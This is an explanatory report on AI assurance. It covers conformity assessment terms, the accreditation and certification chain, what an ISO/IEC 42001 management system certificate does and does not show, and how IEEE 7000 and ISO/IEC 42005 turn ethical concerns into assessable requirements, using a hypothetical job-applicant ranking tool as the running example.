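# Ethical assessment and AI-specific testing in AI assurance standards

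## What is AI assurance, and who checks what?

AI assurance means producing and communicating evidence that an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or the organisation behind it, meets stated requirements. The evidence can be a set of test results, an auditor's report on a company's procedures, or a study of how a system may affect the people it makes decisions about. Companies that build AI and their customers each produce some of this evidence, and others sell assurance services and tools. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) puts the British market at over 524 companies and about £1.01 billion in 2024, and independent third parties make up a fairly small part of it.

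Two kinds of evidence matter especially for AI. Ethical assessment evaluates a system's design and effects against values such as fairness, autonomy and privacy. AI-specific testing measures data, models and behaviour in ways that ordinary software testing does not.

### An example: ranking job applicants

Suppose a software vendor sells a tool that ranks job applicants. The vendor trained it on several client companies' past hiring records. The tool scores each application and uses a language model to write a short summary of it. An employer buys the tool, and its recruiters interview people from the top of the list. The vendor updates the model every few months. Under EU law, the vendor is the provider because it places the system on the market, and the employer is the deployer because it uses the system.

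The employer cannot easily tell whether the tool is any good. Assurance as a service began in accountancy, which has long dealt with a similar problem because investors cannot inspect a company's books themselves. CDEI's *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), from a British government advisory body on data ethics, applies the accountants' model to AI. An assurance engagement has five elements: a relationship between three parties, a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a conclusion. In the example, the vendor is responsible for the tool, an auditor examines it and the employer relies on the result. The subject matter might be the scores the tool gave last year, and the criterion might be a stated limit on the gap between men's and women's chances of reaching the interview list. The auditor collects the tool's logs as evidence and writes a conclusion.

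CDEI also distinguishes trust from trustworthiness. People can trust a system that does not deserve it, or distrust one that does. Matching trust to trustworthiness requires finding out how the system behaves and then explaining the findings to people who lack the expertise to check them.

### Testing, inspection, audit, certification, accreditation

*AI assessments*, by the accountancy body ACCA and the accountancy firm EY, found that policy texts on AI use "audit", "assurance", "certification" and "verification" interchangeably, and sometimes use "audit" to include investigative journalism. The standards bodies use a stricter vocabulary, which comes from older work on factory goods, laboratories and management systems.

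*Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines conformity assessment as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". A specified requirement is any stated need or expectation, whether detailed or general. "The tool shall be fair" would therefore qualify, but it leaves nearly everything to the assessor's judgment. ACCA and EY warn that criteria this vague can make it hard to give any assurance.

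Testing means following a procedure to determine one or more characteristics of a thing. A laboratory might run 10,000 old applications through the ranking tool and report how many of the people who later did well in the job appear in the top tenth. The result is a number, which becomes a pass or a fail only when someone compares it with a requirement. An inspector makes that comparison as well as examining the thing, and uses professional judgement where the requirements are general. An auditor gathers information and evaluates it objectively against requirements set beforehand, and might ask the vendor who approved the last model update and on what evidence. New York City requires a "bias audit" for hiring tools, but this consists largely of calculating selection or scoring rates for different groups, so by these definitions it is closer to a test.

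Validation and verification also have narrow meanings here. Verification confirms that a claim about the past is true, such as the vendor's claim that the tool halved screening time in a trial. Validation confirms that a claim about a future use is plausible, such as the claim that the tool will also work for hiring nurses. Software engineers use the same two words differently, which causes a lot of confusion.

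Certification comes at the end. Someone reviews the test or audit results and decides whether they demonstrate conformity. If they do, an independent body issues a written statement of conformity. A firm's own statement about its product is called a declaration. A statement of conformity is not in itself a legal guarantee. It needs surveillance, meaning repeated checks, to stay valid, and the issuer can suspend or withdraw it. Accreditation is an independent statement that a certification body or laboratory is competent, impartial and consistent in specific activities.

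### First, second and third parties

The standards bodies also classify assessments by the assessor's relation to the thing assessed. A first-party assessment comes from whoever provides the thing, a second-party assessment from someone with an interest in using it, and a third-party assessment from someone independent of the provider with no such interest.

ISO/IEC classify an audit more by who controls it than by who carries it out, so an "external audit" is not necessarily independent. If the vendor hires a consultant to run an internal audit under its direction, the audit is still first-party. If an outside firm audits the vendor on the employer's behalf and under the employer's control, the audit is second-party.

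Second-party checks get less attention than certificates, but they may reach more systems. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* points out that most organisations buy AI rather than build it, so purchasing is one of the main points of control. ISO/IEC's examples of second parties also include regulators who enforce consumer protection law, because they represent users' interests. Applicants don't fit easily into this scheme because they neither provide the tool nor use it, yet the ranking affects them most.

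### Who checks the checkers

A certificate is worth little unless its issuer is competent, so the system has further layers of assessment above the certification body. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report by the European standards bodies on conformity assessment for AI, sets them out as a chain of levels with standards for each. The main links are these:

| Body under assessment | Who assesses it | Standard it has to meet |
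|---|---|---|
| Accreditation body | Other accreditation bodies, as peers | ISO/IEC 17011 |
| Certification body for management systems | Accreditation body | ISO/IEC 17021-1 |
| Certification body for products, processes and services | Accreditation body | ISO/IEC 17065 |
| Certification body for persons | Accreditation body | ISO/IEC 17024 |
| Testing laboratory | Accreditation body | ISO/IEC 17025 |
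| The vendor or its tool | Certification body or laboratory | The standard for that organisation or product |

This chain already works for one AI standard. ISO/IEC 42001 specifies an AI management system, meaning an organisation's policies, roles and processes for developing or using AI. ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025) reports that the British certification body BSI announced its accreditation to certify organisations against the standard in November 2025. UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, granted the accreditation after a detailed assessment of BSI's technical capability. To get a certificate this way, the vendor would have to meet ISO/IEC 42001. BSI has to meet ISO/IEC 17021-1 and the additional requirements for auditing AI management systems in ISO/IEC 42006, both listed in UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*.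 UKAS has to meet ISO/IEC 17011.

Accreditation bodies have no higher authority above them, so they evaluate one another. Global Accreditation Cooperation (2026) took over this arrangement from two older organisations, ILAC and IAF, on 1 January 2026. The arrangement is meant to secure mutual recognition, so that a certificate from an accredited body in one country carries the same weight in another. ISO writes standards but is not part of the chain of accreditation and certification and, as its *Conformity assessment* states, does not certify anyone. A firm that calls itself "ISO certified" holds a certificate from another body, and a buyer should find out which body issued it and who accredited that body.

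The buyer should also check which tests a laboratory's accreditation covers. *ISO/IEC Standard 17025*, from the American accreditation body IAS, describes laboratory accreditation as recognition of competence in specific tests. Biometric Update's *BixeLab accredited by NIST for biometric bias testing* reports that one such laboratory, BixeLab, is accredited by a programme of the US standards agency NIST to measure how the performance of biometric systems, such as face recognition, varies across demographic groups. This accreditation would not cover bias testing of a tool that ranks job applications, because the standard behind it, ISO/IEC 19795-10, concerns biometrics.

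Accountants can also give independent opinions under ISAE 3000, their general standard for assurance on matters other than financial statements. ACCA and EY describe how an accountant could use it to evaluate an AI management system against ISO/IEC 42001, though both organisations have an obvious interest in accountants getting that work. The Japanese Standards Association (JSA, 2026) reports concern among people involved with CASCO, ISO's committee on conformity assessment, that audit and law firms could sideline existing assessment bodies.

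### Organisation, process, product, person

ISO/IEC 17000 allows almost anything to be the object of an assessment, including data, a design or a claim. Four objects matter most for AI, and each has its own requirements:

- **An organisation.** The vendor's management system can earn a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001.
- **A process.** A certification body could certify the procedure that the vendor, or an auditor, follows to test for bias. The UK government found few efforts of this kind, since many of the underlying standards are new and not yet in wide use.
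- **A product or system.** The object is the ranking tool itself. CEN-CENELEC name ISO/IEC 17065 as the preferred standard for bodies that certify high-risk AI systems as third parties under the EU AI Act.
- **A person.** PECB (2026), a certification body, gained UKAS accreditation in August 2026 to certify individuals as lead auditors and lead implementers for ISO/IEC 42001.

People can easily mistake passing one of these checks for passing another. A certificate for the vendor's management system shows that the vendor has working procedures for running its AI business, but its tool may still rank people badly. A certified bias-testing process is consistent and repeatable, and it may well find that the tool is biased. A certified auditor has shown competence but may never have seen this product. A test of the tool comes closest to what the employer wants to know, but it covers one version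 of the tool on one set of data. The vendor will replace that version within months, and ACCA and EY note that drift in a model's results can make an assessment out of date even sooner.

An organisation's procedures are still relevant to its product. CEN-CENELEC report that, under the older European directives, the independent bodies assessing medical devices with software insisted on examining the manufacturer's full quality system, because nobody can test software exhaustively and checks on the finished product gave too little assurance. The present regulations no longer require this, yet CEN-CENELEC know of no manufacturer of software devices that has chosen to do without it. For AI, JSA describes a standard in development, ISO/IEC 42007, for schemes that would combine product certification with management system certification, since an AI product may keep changing after its assessment.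 The employer has good reason to want both kinds of evidence, and should not accept the vendor's management certificate as a substitute for results on the tool.

### Which documents an assessor can certify against

A certificate attests that something meets requirements. ISO and IEC documents use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. A certification body therefore cannot certify a firm against a document that contains only recommendations, however closely the firm follows them.

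A document's title page only roughly indicates whether it sets requirements or gives guidance. The catalogue of CASCO's publications in iTeh Standards' *ISO/CASCO* includes both kinds. ISO/IEC 17021-1 is an International Standard that sets requirements for certification bodies, but another full standard from the same committee only recommends good practice. Technical specifications vary too. One sets competence requirements for auditors of workplace health and safety systems, while another gives guidance on remote auditing. Technical reports inform and do not set requirements. One in the catalogue provides an example of a product certification scheme, and another gives guidelines for certifying services. CEN-CENELEC's document on AI conformity assessment is also a technical report, so no one could certify a vendor's claim of "conformity with CEN/CLC/TR 17894".

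The quickest way to check whether a document can be used for certification is to read the scope statement at the front. Certification may be possible if the statement reads "specifies requirements", but not if it reads "provides guidance". Some European requirements standards, called harmonised standards, also carry legal weight.

### What each party wants to know

The employer, a regulator and an applicant have different questions about the ranking tool. Some can be answered by testing, and others require a judgement about what is acceptable.

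| Who asks | Questions for testing | Questions for ethical assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Employer (buyer) | Do high scorers do better in the job? Does the tool work on our applicants as well as on the vendor's data? | Which decisions should recruiters keep for themselves? Who answers for a bad ranking? |
| Regulator | How far do selection rates differ by sex or ethnicity? Did the last update change them? | Is a remaining difference justifiable for this job? Did the vendor consider who might suffer harm? |
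| Applicant | Would the same application under another name get the same score? Is the summary of my application accurate? | Is it fair to mark people down for a gap in employment? What explanation do I deserve, and how can I object? |

Ethical assessment and AI-specific testing depend on each other. A laboratory cannot measure selection rates until someone has decided which groups to compare and which step counts as selection, and those decisions involve values. An ethical review of employment gaps would be guesswork without a test of how much such gaps lower a score. CDEI place assurance techniques on a range from impact assessment to formal verification. An impact assessment is a documented study of possible effects on people, and it relies on expert judgement because the harms are uncertain and lie in the future. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system has some exactly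 defined property. CDEI hold that no one can formally guarantee that an AI system's outputs are fair. Practitioners who need both ethical assessment and testing to support a single claim can use an assurance case, a structured argument that links the claim to its evidence.

Who can pursue these questions depends on who has access to the relevant information. The UK government's list of what an outside assessor may need includes training data, outputs, the algorithm and its parameters, records of monitoring and updates, and governance documents. Vendors often withhold this material as commercially confidential, and some have never kept it in a usable form. The employer in the example can run its own past applications through the tool, but it will see the training data only if it negotiated access in the contract. An applicant who suspects the ranking was unfair may have only a rejection email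 as evidence.

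## What does an AI management system certificate show?

The vendor of the ranking tool can earn a certificate for its AI management system under ISO/IEC 42001 without anyone certifying the tool. ISO published the standard on 18 December 2023 (ISO, 2023). Any organisation that provides or uses AI systems can apply it, whatever its size, so the employer could also seek a certificate. The certificate's value to a buyer depends on what the standard requires and how thoroughly the auditors check.

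### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024) reproduces the international text without changes. The main requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which share their numbers and titles with other management system standards, such as ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. A firm that already follows one of those standards can build on its existing system.

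Clauses 4 and 5 require the firm to decide which of its activities the management system will cover, and its top managers to adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The remaining clauses follow the plan-do-check-act cycle, although the standard does not use that name. Clause 6 covers planning, in which the firm sets objectives, assesses risks and chooses measures to address those risks. Clauses 7 and 8 cover the doing, from training staff to carrying out the plans. Clause 9 covers checking, through monitoring, internal audits and a review by top management. Clause 10 covers acting on the results, by correcting whatever went wrong and removing the cause.

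Planning includes an AI risk assessment. The firm sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable. It then identifies risks that could affect its AI objectives and estimates how likely each one is and what consequences it would have for the firm, individuals and society. It compares these estimates with its criteria to decide which risks to treat first. The vendor might find that its tool could mark down applicants who took time off to care for children, rate this risk as likely and serious, and rank it first. Management must approve the treatment plan and accept any remaining risk.

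The standard also requires an AI system impact assessment, which starts from the people the system may affect, whereas the risk assessment centres on the firm's objectives. The firm has to work out how the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and society. It has to consider the social setting and the jurisdictions in which the system will operate, document the result and take it into account in the risk assessment. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42005, gives guidance on carrying out impact assessments.

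### The 38 controls and the Statement of Applicability

After assessing its risks, the firm chooses controls, which are measures that change or contain a risk. Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls under nine headings: policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the system's life cycle, data, information for interested parties, use of AI, and relations with suppliers and customers. One control requires the firm to document where its data came from. Another requires it to give outsiders a way to report harm, which a rejected applicant could use.

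The firm does not have to use all 38 controls. It compares the controls it has chosen with the list to check that it has missed nothing necessary, and it can add its own. It then writes a Statement of Applicability, which sets out the controls it considers necessary and its reasons for including some controls and excluding others. An employer that buys all its AI might exclude the control on documenting system design, because it designs no systems.

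Two certified firms can therefore have quite different controls, so a buyer needs to see the Statement to know what a certificate covers. A firm need only make its chosen controls available to interested parties "as appropriate", so it may decline to show them to a buyer.

### Where ethics and testing appear in the text

The standard covers ethical assessment mainly through the impact assessment, and testing mainly through a control on "verification and validation". As in software engineering, this means checking that a system meets its specification and works for its intended purpose.

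| | Impact assessment | Verification and validation |
|---|---|---|
| Controls in Annex A | A.5.2 to A.5.5 | A.6.2.4 |
| Also in the main clauses? | Yes, in 6.1.4 and 8.4 | No |
| What the firm has to do | Assess and document possible effects on individuals, groups and society | Define and document its measures, and specify criteria for using them |
| Who decides what result is acceptable | The firm | The firm |

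A firm cannot avoid the impact assessment by excluding the controls in A.5, because the main clauses also require one. They contain no equivalent requirement for testing. Clause 9 requires the firm to monitor and measure, but the firm decides what. In principle, a firm could exclude the control on verification and validation if it could justify doing so, though a vendor that trains its own models would find that hard to justify to an auditor.

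No control sets a pass mark for a system's behaviour. The vendor has to define how it will test the ranking tool, but it chooses the tests and the criteria. It also has to ensure that its data meet quality requirements, which it writes itself. Annex B, which gives guidance on each control, mentions "acceptable error rates" without proposing any.

The guidance comes closest to a number when it uses the F1 score as an example of a performance measure. This score combines precision, the share of a system's picks that are right, with recall, the share of all the right answers that it picks:

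F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the tool puts 100 applicants at the top of its list and 60 of them are suitable. Its precision is 0.6. If there are 120 suitable applicants in total, its recall is 60/120, or 0.5, and its F1 is about 0.55. According to the guidance, a firm can choose F1 as its measure and set the value it expects its system to reach. If one firm set 0.5 and another set 0.8, the tool would pass at the first and fail at the second, and both firms could hold certificates.

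The firm has to meet its own requirements before it deploys a system, but if the system fails a test, the guidance allows the firm to reconsider the intended use or the performance requirements themselves. This freedom is reasonable because the standard is meant for hospitals, banks and armed forces as well as software vendors, and no single error rate would suit them all. But it means that the certificate gives no information about how well a system performs.

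### How a certification audit runs

The audit procedure comes from ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006 adds rules for AI. *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board for certification bodies (NABCB), lists the requirements of both.

The vendor applies to a certification body and proposes a scope, which could be the whole company or one division. The certification body must ensure that the scope includes all the significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. An employer should still read the scope on the certificate, because a vendor with several products may have left the ranking tool out. Before the audit, the vendor must also declare any confidential material it will not show, such as source code or raw data. If the certification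 body cannot audit the management system properly without that material, the audit must wait until they agree on access.

Stage 1 is largely a review of documents. The auditors read the AI policy, the risk assessment and the other documents that ISO/IEC 42001 requires, and judge whether the firm is ready for stage 2. *Checklist ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015* (2023), from SADCAS, a regional accreditation body in southern Africa, also includes discussions with staff and a check on whether internal audits and management reviews are under way. The auditors point out anything that could count as a failure later, and the firm gets time to fix it.

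In stage 2 the auditors visit the firm and look for evidence that it does what its documents describe. They interview people, watch them work and read records. Suppose the vendor's procedure requires a test report and a manager's approval for every update of the model. An auditor might pick two of last year's five updates, ask for the reports and approvals, and then ask an engineer what happens when a test fails. The auditors cannot look at everything, so they must tell the firm, and state in their report, that their findings are based on a sample.

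The auditors may go beyond interviews, observation and records, but no rule requires them to test the ranking tool by feeding it applications and examining the order it produces. They check whether the vendor's management system can help it meet its legal duties, but they do not certify that the vendor obeys the law. NABCB's checklist includes a note that this kind of audit "is not a legal compliance audit". A separate European standard, EN 18286, covers quality management for the EU AI Act.

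An auditor who finds an update with no test report records a nonconformity, naming the requirement and the evidence. The auditor may not suggest a cause or a remedy, so the vendor has to work out the cause and propose a correction. If the nonconformity is major, the certification body must verify the correction before it grants the certificate. If it cannot do so within six months of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2. For a minor nonconformity, an acceptable plan is enough, so a newly certified firm may still have known faults to correct.

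Someone who took no part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate, which normally lasts three years. Auditors return at least once in each calendar year, the first time within 12 months of the decision. On these surveillance visits they look at representative parts of the system, including complaints, changes and what the firm did about earlier nonconformities. In the third year they carry out a recertification audit, which covers all the requirements again. The certification body can also visit at short notice to investigate a complaint. SADCAS lists serious or persistent failure and refusal of audits among the grounds for suspending a certificate.

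The vendor has to report changes that may affect its management system. The examples in ISO/IEC 17021-1 include a new owner and the departure of key technical staff, but not a new version of a model. The vendor updates its model every few months, so it may release several versions to customers between two audit visits, and the auditors may sample none of them.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025, a year and a half after the standard that firms are certified against. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) links its criteria for auditors' competence to the newness of this certification market. An experienced factory auditor may never have looked at a machine learning project.

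Each auditor must have at least four years of full-time work in IT or data protection and at least one year of experience with AI. Auditors also need at least 24 hours of training and recent experience of auditing management systems. The team as a whole must know about impact assessment, data quality and bias, and be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system that failed. For example, if the vendor's complaints file showed that the tool had rejected every applicant from one college, the team should be able to find out whether the fault lay in data selection, testing or complaint handling.

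One year of AI-related work is not much experience for judging whether a vendor has chosen sensible tests. Team leaders should have taken part in at least three audits against ISO/IEC 42001, but during a transition period of up to two years after the year of publication, three information security audits are enough.

A mandatory annex governs how long an audit takes. The certification body can divide the time among its team but cannot reduce the total, and it must add time if it needs to check whether a nonconformity has been corrected. Without such a rule, a certification body could attract clients by offering shorter and cheaper audits.

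The rules on impartiality are stricter than those for other management systems. A certification body must not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk. It must not carry out their internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection" or "assessment". It may teach courses open to the public if it gives only generic information. It must not outsource audits, although ISO/IEC 17021-1 allows this under certain conditions.

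ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the certificate to identify the version of the Statement of Applicability it is based on, and to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. The vendor can mention its certified management system in a brochure for the ranking tool, but it cannot put the certification mark on the tool or imply that the tool itself is certified.

### A certified vendor with a bad tool

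Suppose the vendor will release a new version only if the top tenth of its ranking contains at least 15% of the applicants who later did well in the job. A random order would put about 10% of them there, so the threshold is low. The vendor tests each version on old applications for office jobs. The latest version reaches 18%, a manager approves the release, and an auditor who samples this version finds the test report and the approval in order.

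The employer then runs its own past applications for nursing posts through the tool. The top tenth contains 11% of the people who turned out to be good nurses, only slightly more than the 10% expected if the applications were ranked at random.

The vendor can still deserve its certificate, because it followed its procedure. The faults are the low criterion and the choice of test data, both of which ISO/IEC 42001 leaves to the vendor. A good auditor might raise them. The guidance in Annex B covers how well test data represent the intended use, and recommends telling customers the limits within which a system is valid. If the vendor had marketed the tool to hospitals, the auditor could ask why its risk assessment did not mention nurses. Even then, the auditor would be judging how the vendor reached its decisions, not measuring the tool.

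The same 18% could count against the vendor in other circumstances. If its criterion had been 30%, releasing this version would have broken its procedure. If hospitals had complained and nobody had investigated, the auditors could record that as a nonconformity too. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires auditors to determine whether the firm has achieved its management system's objectives, so a vendor that missed its own accuracy target would have to explain why. This gives firms a reason to choose easy or vague targets, and the management system standard requires measurable objectives only "if practicable".

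### Does it only certify paperwork?

The wording of Annex A gives some support to the objection that a certificate like this one only certifies paperwork. Of the 38 controls, 25 require the firm to document something, and none requires a system to reach a stated level of accuracy or fairness, so a firm with good documentation and a poor product could do well on them.

The main reply is that an organisation's controls persist when its models change. A procedure that requires a test before every release applies to both the March and September versions of the ranking tool, whereas a test of the March version gives little evidence about the September one. The Bureau of Indian Standards' text requires firms to repeat their risk and impact assessments at planned intervals and when they propose significant changes. Its guidance also covers drift, where a system's performance changes because the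 incoming data have changed, even though the model has not. If applicants start writing their applications with AI, for instance, the tool's scores may come to mean something different. A vendor that monitors its tool might notice this, but a certificate for one tested version would not reveal it. Stage 2 also helps answer the objection, because the auditors look for evidence that people follow the documents.

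This reply is sound, but it depends on what the procedures contain. A vendor that holds every version to a 15% criterion will keep releasing poor versions, even though its records are in order. The employer can check for this by asking for the Statement of Applicability, the release criteria and the latest test results for jobs like its own. A certified vendor should have most of these on file, but the certificate does not oblige it to share the test results.

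## How do standards turn ethical concerns into something assessable?

ISO/IEC 42001 requires the vendor of the ranking tool to consider how the tool could affect people, but the vendor decides which effects matter and how much harm is too much. Other standards describe how to make these decisions and record them so that an outsider can check them.

Many organisations start from a list of principles. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) counts over 80 institutions that have published lists of values for digital technology. The five most widely accepted values are transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, accountability and privacy. But an assessor cannot check a tool against a single word such as "fairness". *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) sets out the steps between naming a value and certifying a tool. A law requires fairness,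 a standard defines it, an assessment procedure explains how to check it, a metric measures it and a certificate records the result. The paper also notes that laws may require a fairness assessment without specifying a method.

### IEEE 7000, step by step

IEEE, an international association of engineers that writes standards, approved IEEE 7000 in June 2021. ISO and IEC adopted it in November 2022 as ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Standard model process for addressing ethical concerns during system design* (2022). It applies to any product or service, including AI systems. It sets out five processes: exploring the context, eliciting and ranking values, defining ethical requirements, designing around the risks to those requirements, and managing transparency. It does not prescribe the values a system must respect.

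Spiekermann was vice-chair of the group that wrote the standard and Winkler was a member, so their account of these steps is well informed, but they have a stake in the standard.

The team begins by describing how the system will operate, in what setting, and whom it will affect. The ranking tool will affect applicants and recruiters as well as the vendor's paying customers. According to the standard's introduction, the work is easier when the organisation is ready to involve a wide group of stakeholders and its leaders support the work and allow enough time for it. A "Value Lead", who should know moral philosophy and understand system development well, guides the discussions. The Value Lead is not "the person in charge of ethics", because the whole team shares that responsibility.

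Spiekermann and Winkler want teams to begin without a ready-made list of principles, since a list can steer people towards the values on it. The standard has an annex of typical ethical values, but it is for information only. In an exercise that Spiekermann and Winkler describe, students in Vienna examined a system for tracking customers' location inside a fashion shop with an older clientele. Students who had read a list of principles chose privacy as the most important issue. Another group, who read no list but visited the shop and talked to its customers, chose helpfulness. The customers wanted staff to reach them quickly, and privacy mattered less to them if they got help in return. Since the groups seem to have differed in both the list and the shop visit, the exercise cannot show which one led to the different choices.

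The team then discusses three questions with representatives of the people affected. Each question comes from a moral theory:

- **Utilitarianism** judges actions by their consequences. The team considers which values the system would help or harm if people used it at scale. If hundreds of employers bought the ranking tool, one quirk in its scoring could keep the same person out of work everywhere.
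- **Virtue ethics** is about character. The team considers how the system would affect people's character in the long run. Recruiters who lean on the ranking might lose the habit of judging applications for themselves.
- **Duty ethics**, which the standard takes from Kant, is about principles that people should follow whatever the consequences. Team members consider which of their own principles the system affects and which of these they want society to keep. One might be that a person must answer for every rejection.

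A team can add a fourth question from the philosophical or spiritual tradition of the place where people will use the system. For the discussion, Spiekermann and Winkler refer to Jürgen Habermas's discourse ethics, under which a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in free and equal discussion.

The answers make a long and untidy list, which the team sorts using terms derived from the philosopher Max Scheler. A core value is central to the system and something people want for its own sake, such as helpfulness in the shop. A value quality is a way the core value shows itself, such as quick access to staff, or something that undermines it. A value disposition is the feature that makes a value quality possible, such as a large green help button in the shop's app. People rarely name every quality of a value, so the team fills the gaps from law and philosophy. For example,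 someone worried about privacy may mention secret recordings but not the other protections in European data protection law.

Executives and stakeholder representatives then rank the core values, using seven criteria. Stakeholders should agree that the system is good for society and avoids unnecessary harm. The organisation should not use people merely as a means to an end, and its leaders should be able to accept responsibility for the ranking under their own principles. The ranking should also fit the organisation's stated ethical principles and its business mission, preserve the environment as far as possible, and take account of existing ethical guidelines. In the shop example, those guidelines could move privacy above helpfulness, even if customers preferred helpfulness.

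Spiekermann and Winkler say that this procedure does not treat core values as trade-offs. But the ranking sets development priorities, so when time or money runs short, a low-ranked value will lose out much as it would in a trade-off.

The next step is to turn each pair of core value and quality into an ethical value requirement, which can be technical or organisational. For privacy and informed consent, Spiekermann and Winkler suggest requiring that users can consent easily, using information that is instantly accessible and understandable to a layperson. A team can add a numerical target to such a requirement, and a tester can later check whether the system meets it.

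Some requirements need only a management decision, such as the shop hiring enough staff to answer its help button. For others, the team identifies what could prevent the system from meeting the requirement and designs a control against each threat. High-risk systems need a deeper analysis of how likely each threat is, how much damage it could do and what risk remains once the controls are in place.

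A document called the Value Register links core values, qualities, requirements, threats and controls in a numbered chain. An auditor can trace a feature of the finished system back to the concern behind it, or start from a concern and check whether anyone acted on it.

### From "respect" to a log file

Suppose the vendor and the employer follow this process for the ranking tool, and someone at a meeting with past applicants says that "applicants should be treated with respect". Each step of the process makes this concern easier to check but leaves part of it out.

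| Step | Result | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Core value: respect. Quality: a person considers my application before rejecting it. | Other things applicants mean by respect, such as a prompt reply, and the views of people who were not at the meeting |
| Requirement | In at least 95% of rejections, a recruiter first opens the full application and writes a reason that refers to it. | Respect as an attitude, and up to 5% of rejected applicants |
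| Control | The "reject" button stays inactive until the recruiter has opened the application and typed a reason. | Anything the software cannot detect, such as whether the recruiter read the application |
| Evidence | In a sample of 200 rejections, recruiters met the requirement in 194. The other six went through a bulk-rejection screen. | What the experience was like for the applicant |

The result is 97%, so the employer meets its requirement. But suppose the same logs show that in half of these cases the recruiter had the application open for less than nine seconds. Few applicants would consider that respectful. The employer could add a minimum of one minute, but recruiters could then leave an application open for a minute while doing something else.

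Better evidence takes more work to gather. An experienced recruiter could read a sample of rejected applications alongside the reasons for rejection and judge whether the reasons make sense. The employer could also ask rejected applicants how they felt about the process, although many will be unhappy with any process that rejected them. Both methods capture some of what the log omits, but they depend on someone's judgement, which the numerical requirement was supposed to reduce.

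The loss in the first row is the hardest to repair because a concern that nobody raised won't be in the register, so every later check will miss it. If the register shows that applicants asked for prompt replies and the team set this aside, an auditor can find out why. A concern about fairness would go through the same steps, but the team would also have to choose between measures of bias that can conflict.

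### What the case studies found

Spiekermann and Winkler report that stakeholders in three case studies named an average of 16 to 19 values each. For a telemedicine start-up in Vienna, innovation management students identified 54 distinct ways the platform could violate values and 63 values it could promote. The method also uncovered ten times as many potential harms as ordinary development approaches did.

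These figures are good evidence that the three questions make people think of more values and harms. The studies counted ideas and did not follow patients or users afterwards, so they do not show whether the resulting systems treat anyone better. The telemedicine list came from students, and people who had helped develop the standard took part in the research. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (2020), an earlier paper by the same two authors, lists the difficulty of measuring how ethical a system is as a challenge for the method.

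The case studies also show how much the process can require a company to change. The chief technology officer of Yoma, a platform run by UNICEF, estimated that the method would change 80–85% of how one designs a system, and said they would "definitely use it again". The telemedicine company had already settled on its business purpose when the ethical work began, and its managers were reluctant to change much.

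This is a problem for an employer that buys a finished ranking tool. The employer can still apply the process to its own hiring procedure, but it has little influence on the tool's design. The vendor may have a similar problem with its own suppliers. Spiekermann and Winkler say the standard requires partners who will give access to their systems. If the vendor licenses the language model that writes the summaries, it may not get that access, and would then have to find another supplier or build the component itself.

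### ISO/IEC 42005: recording benefits and harms

An impact assessment can start later than work under IEEE 7000, because it examines the effects of a system that may already exist. ISO/IEC's *AI system impact assessment* (ISO/IEC 42005), published in May 2025, gives international guidance on how to do one. It applies to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI, so both the vendor and the employer could follow it. The standard contains only guidance, so no one can certify the vendor against it, although CMS's *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, a law firm's summary, describes its "key requirements". An annex to the standard explains how to use it with ISO/IEC 42001.

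The organisation decides when an assessment is due. According to ISO/IEC's final draft (2025), it can limit full assessments to high-risk systems if it writes down what it counts as high-risk, and it can use a shorter assessment to sort its systems. It should consider a new assessment when the system's use, users, data or performance changes, when the law changes, or when it moves into another country or sector. It should carry out the assessment before making the change that prompted it.

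For a vendor that updates its model every few months, this could mean an ethical assessment for every update. But the wording "should consider" lets the vendor decide that an update is too small to matter. The vendor may need to test the new version to find out how small the update is, so whether it repeats the ethical assessment depends partly on a test.

The standard defines an interested party as anyone who can be affected by a decision or who believes they are, which includes a rejected applicant. The final draft's examples of people who can contribute to an assessment include developers, sales staff, lawyers and labour representatives. CMS adds that a good assessment involves consulting users, vulnerable groups and others whom the system affects directly or indirectly. However, the organisation chooses whom to invite, and it can invite its legal department more easily than the applicants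 it rejected.

The written assessment covers:

- the system's purpose, its capabilities, and its intended and unintended uses
- the data, including their quality, and the algorithms and models
- the places and languages in which the system will operate, and the complexity of that setting
- the people it affects, and other interested parties
- benefits and harms, including those from failures and foreseeable misuse
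- measures to address these benefits and harms.

The standard distinguishes unintended use from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Using the ranking tool to choose which current staff to dismiss would be an unintended use, because the vendor designed it to rank applicants. Foreseeable misuse comes from predictable behaviour by the intended users. For example, recruiters might consider only the top 20 names.

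CMS lists accountability, transparency, fairness, privacy, reliability, safety, explainability and the environment as areas to check for benefits and harms. The assessors should estimate how large and how likely each effect is, and record how different objectives may interact. The ranking tool might save recruiters 15 hours a week but reduce the chances of applicants who took time off to care for relatives. A useful assessment reports these effects separately instead of adding them together, because they fall on different people and whoever approves the tool should be able to see who would be harmed.

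The organisation should set thresholds for sensitive uses, meaning uses that can have a significant adverse impact on people, and decide who must approve them. It also decides who signs off the assessment and when someone outside should validate it. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the standard sets no limit on acceptable harm.

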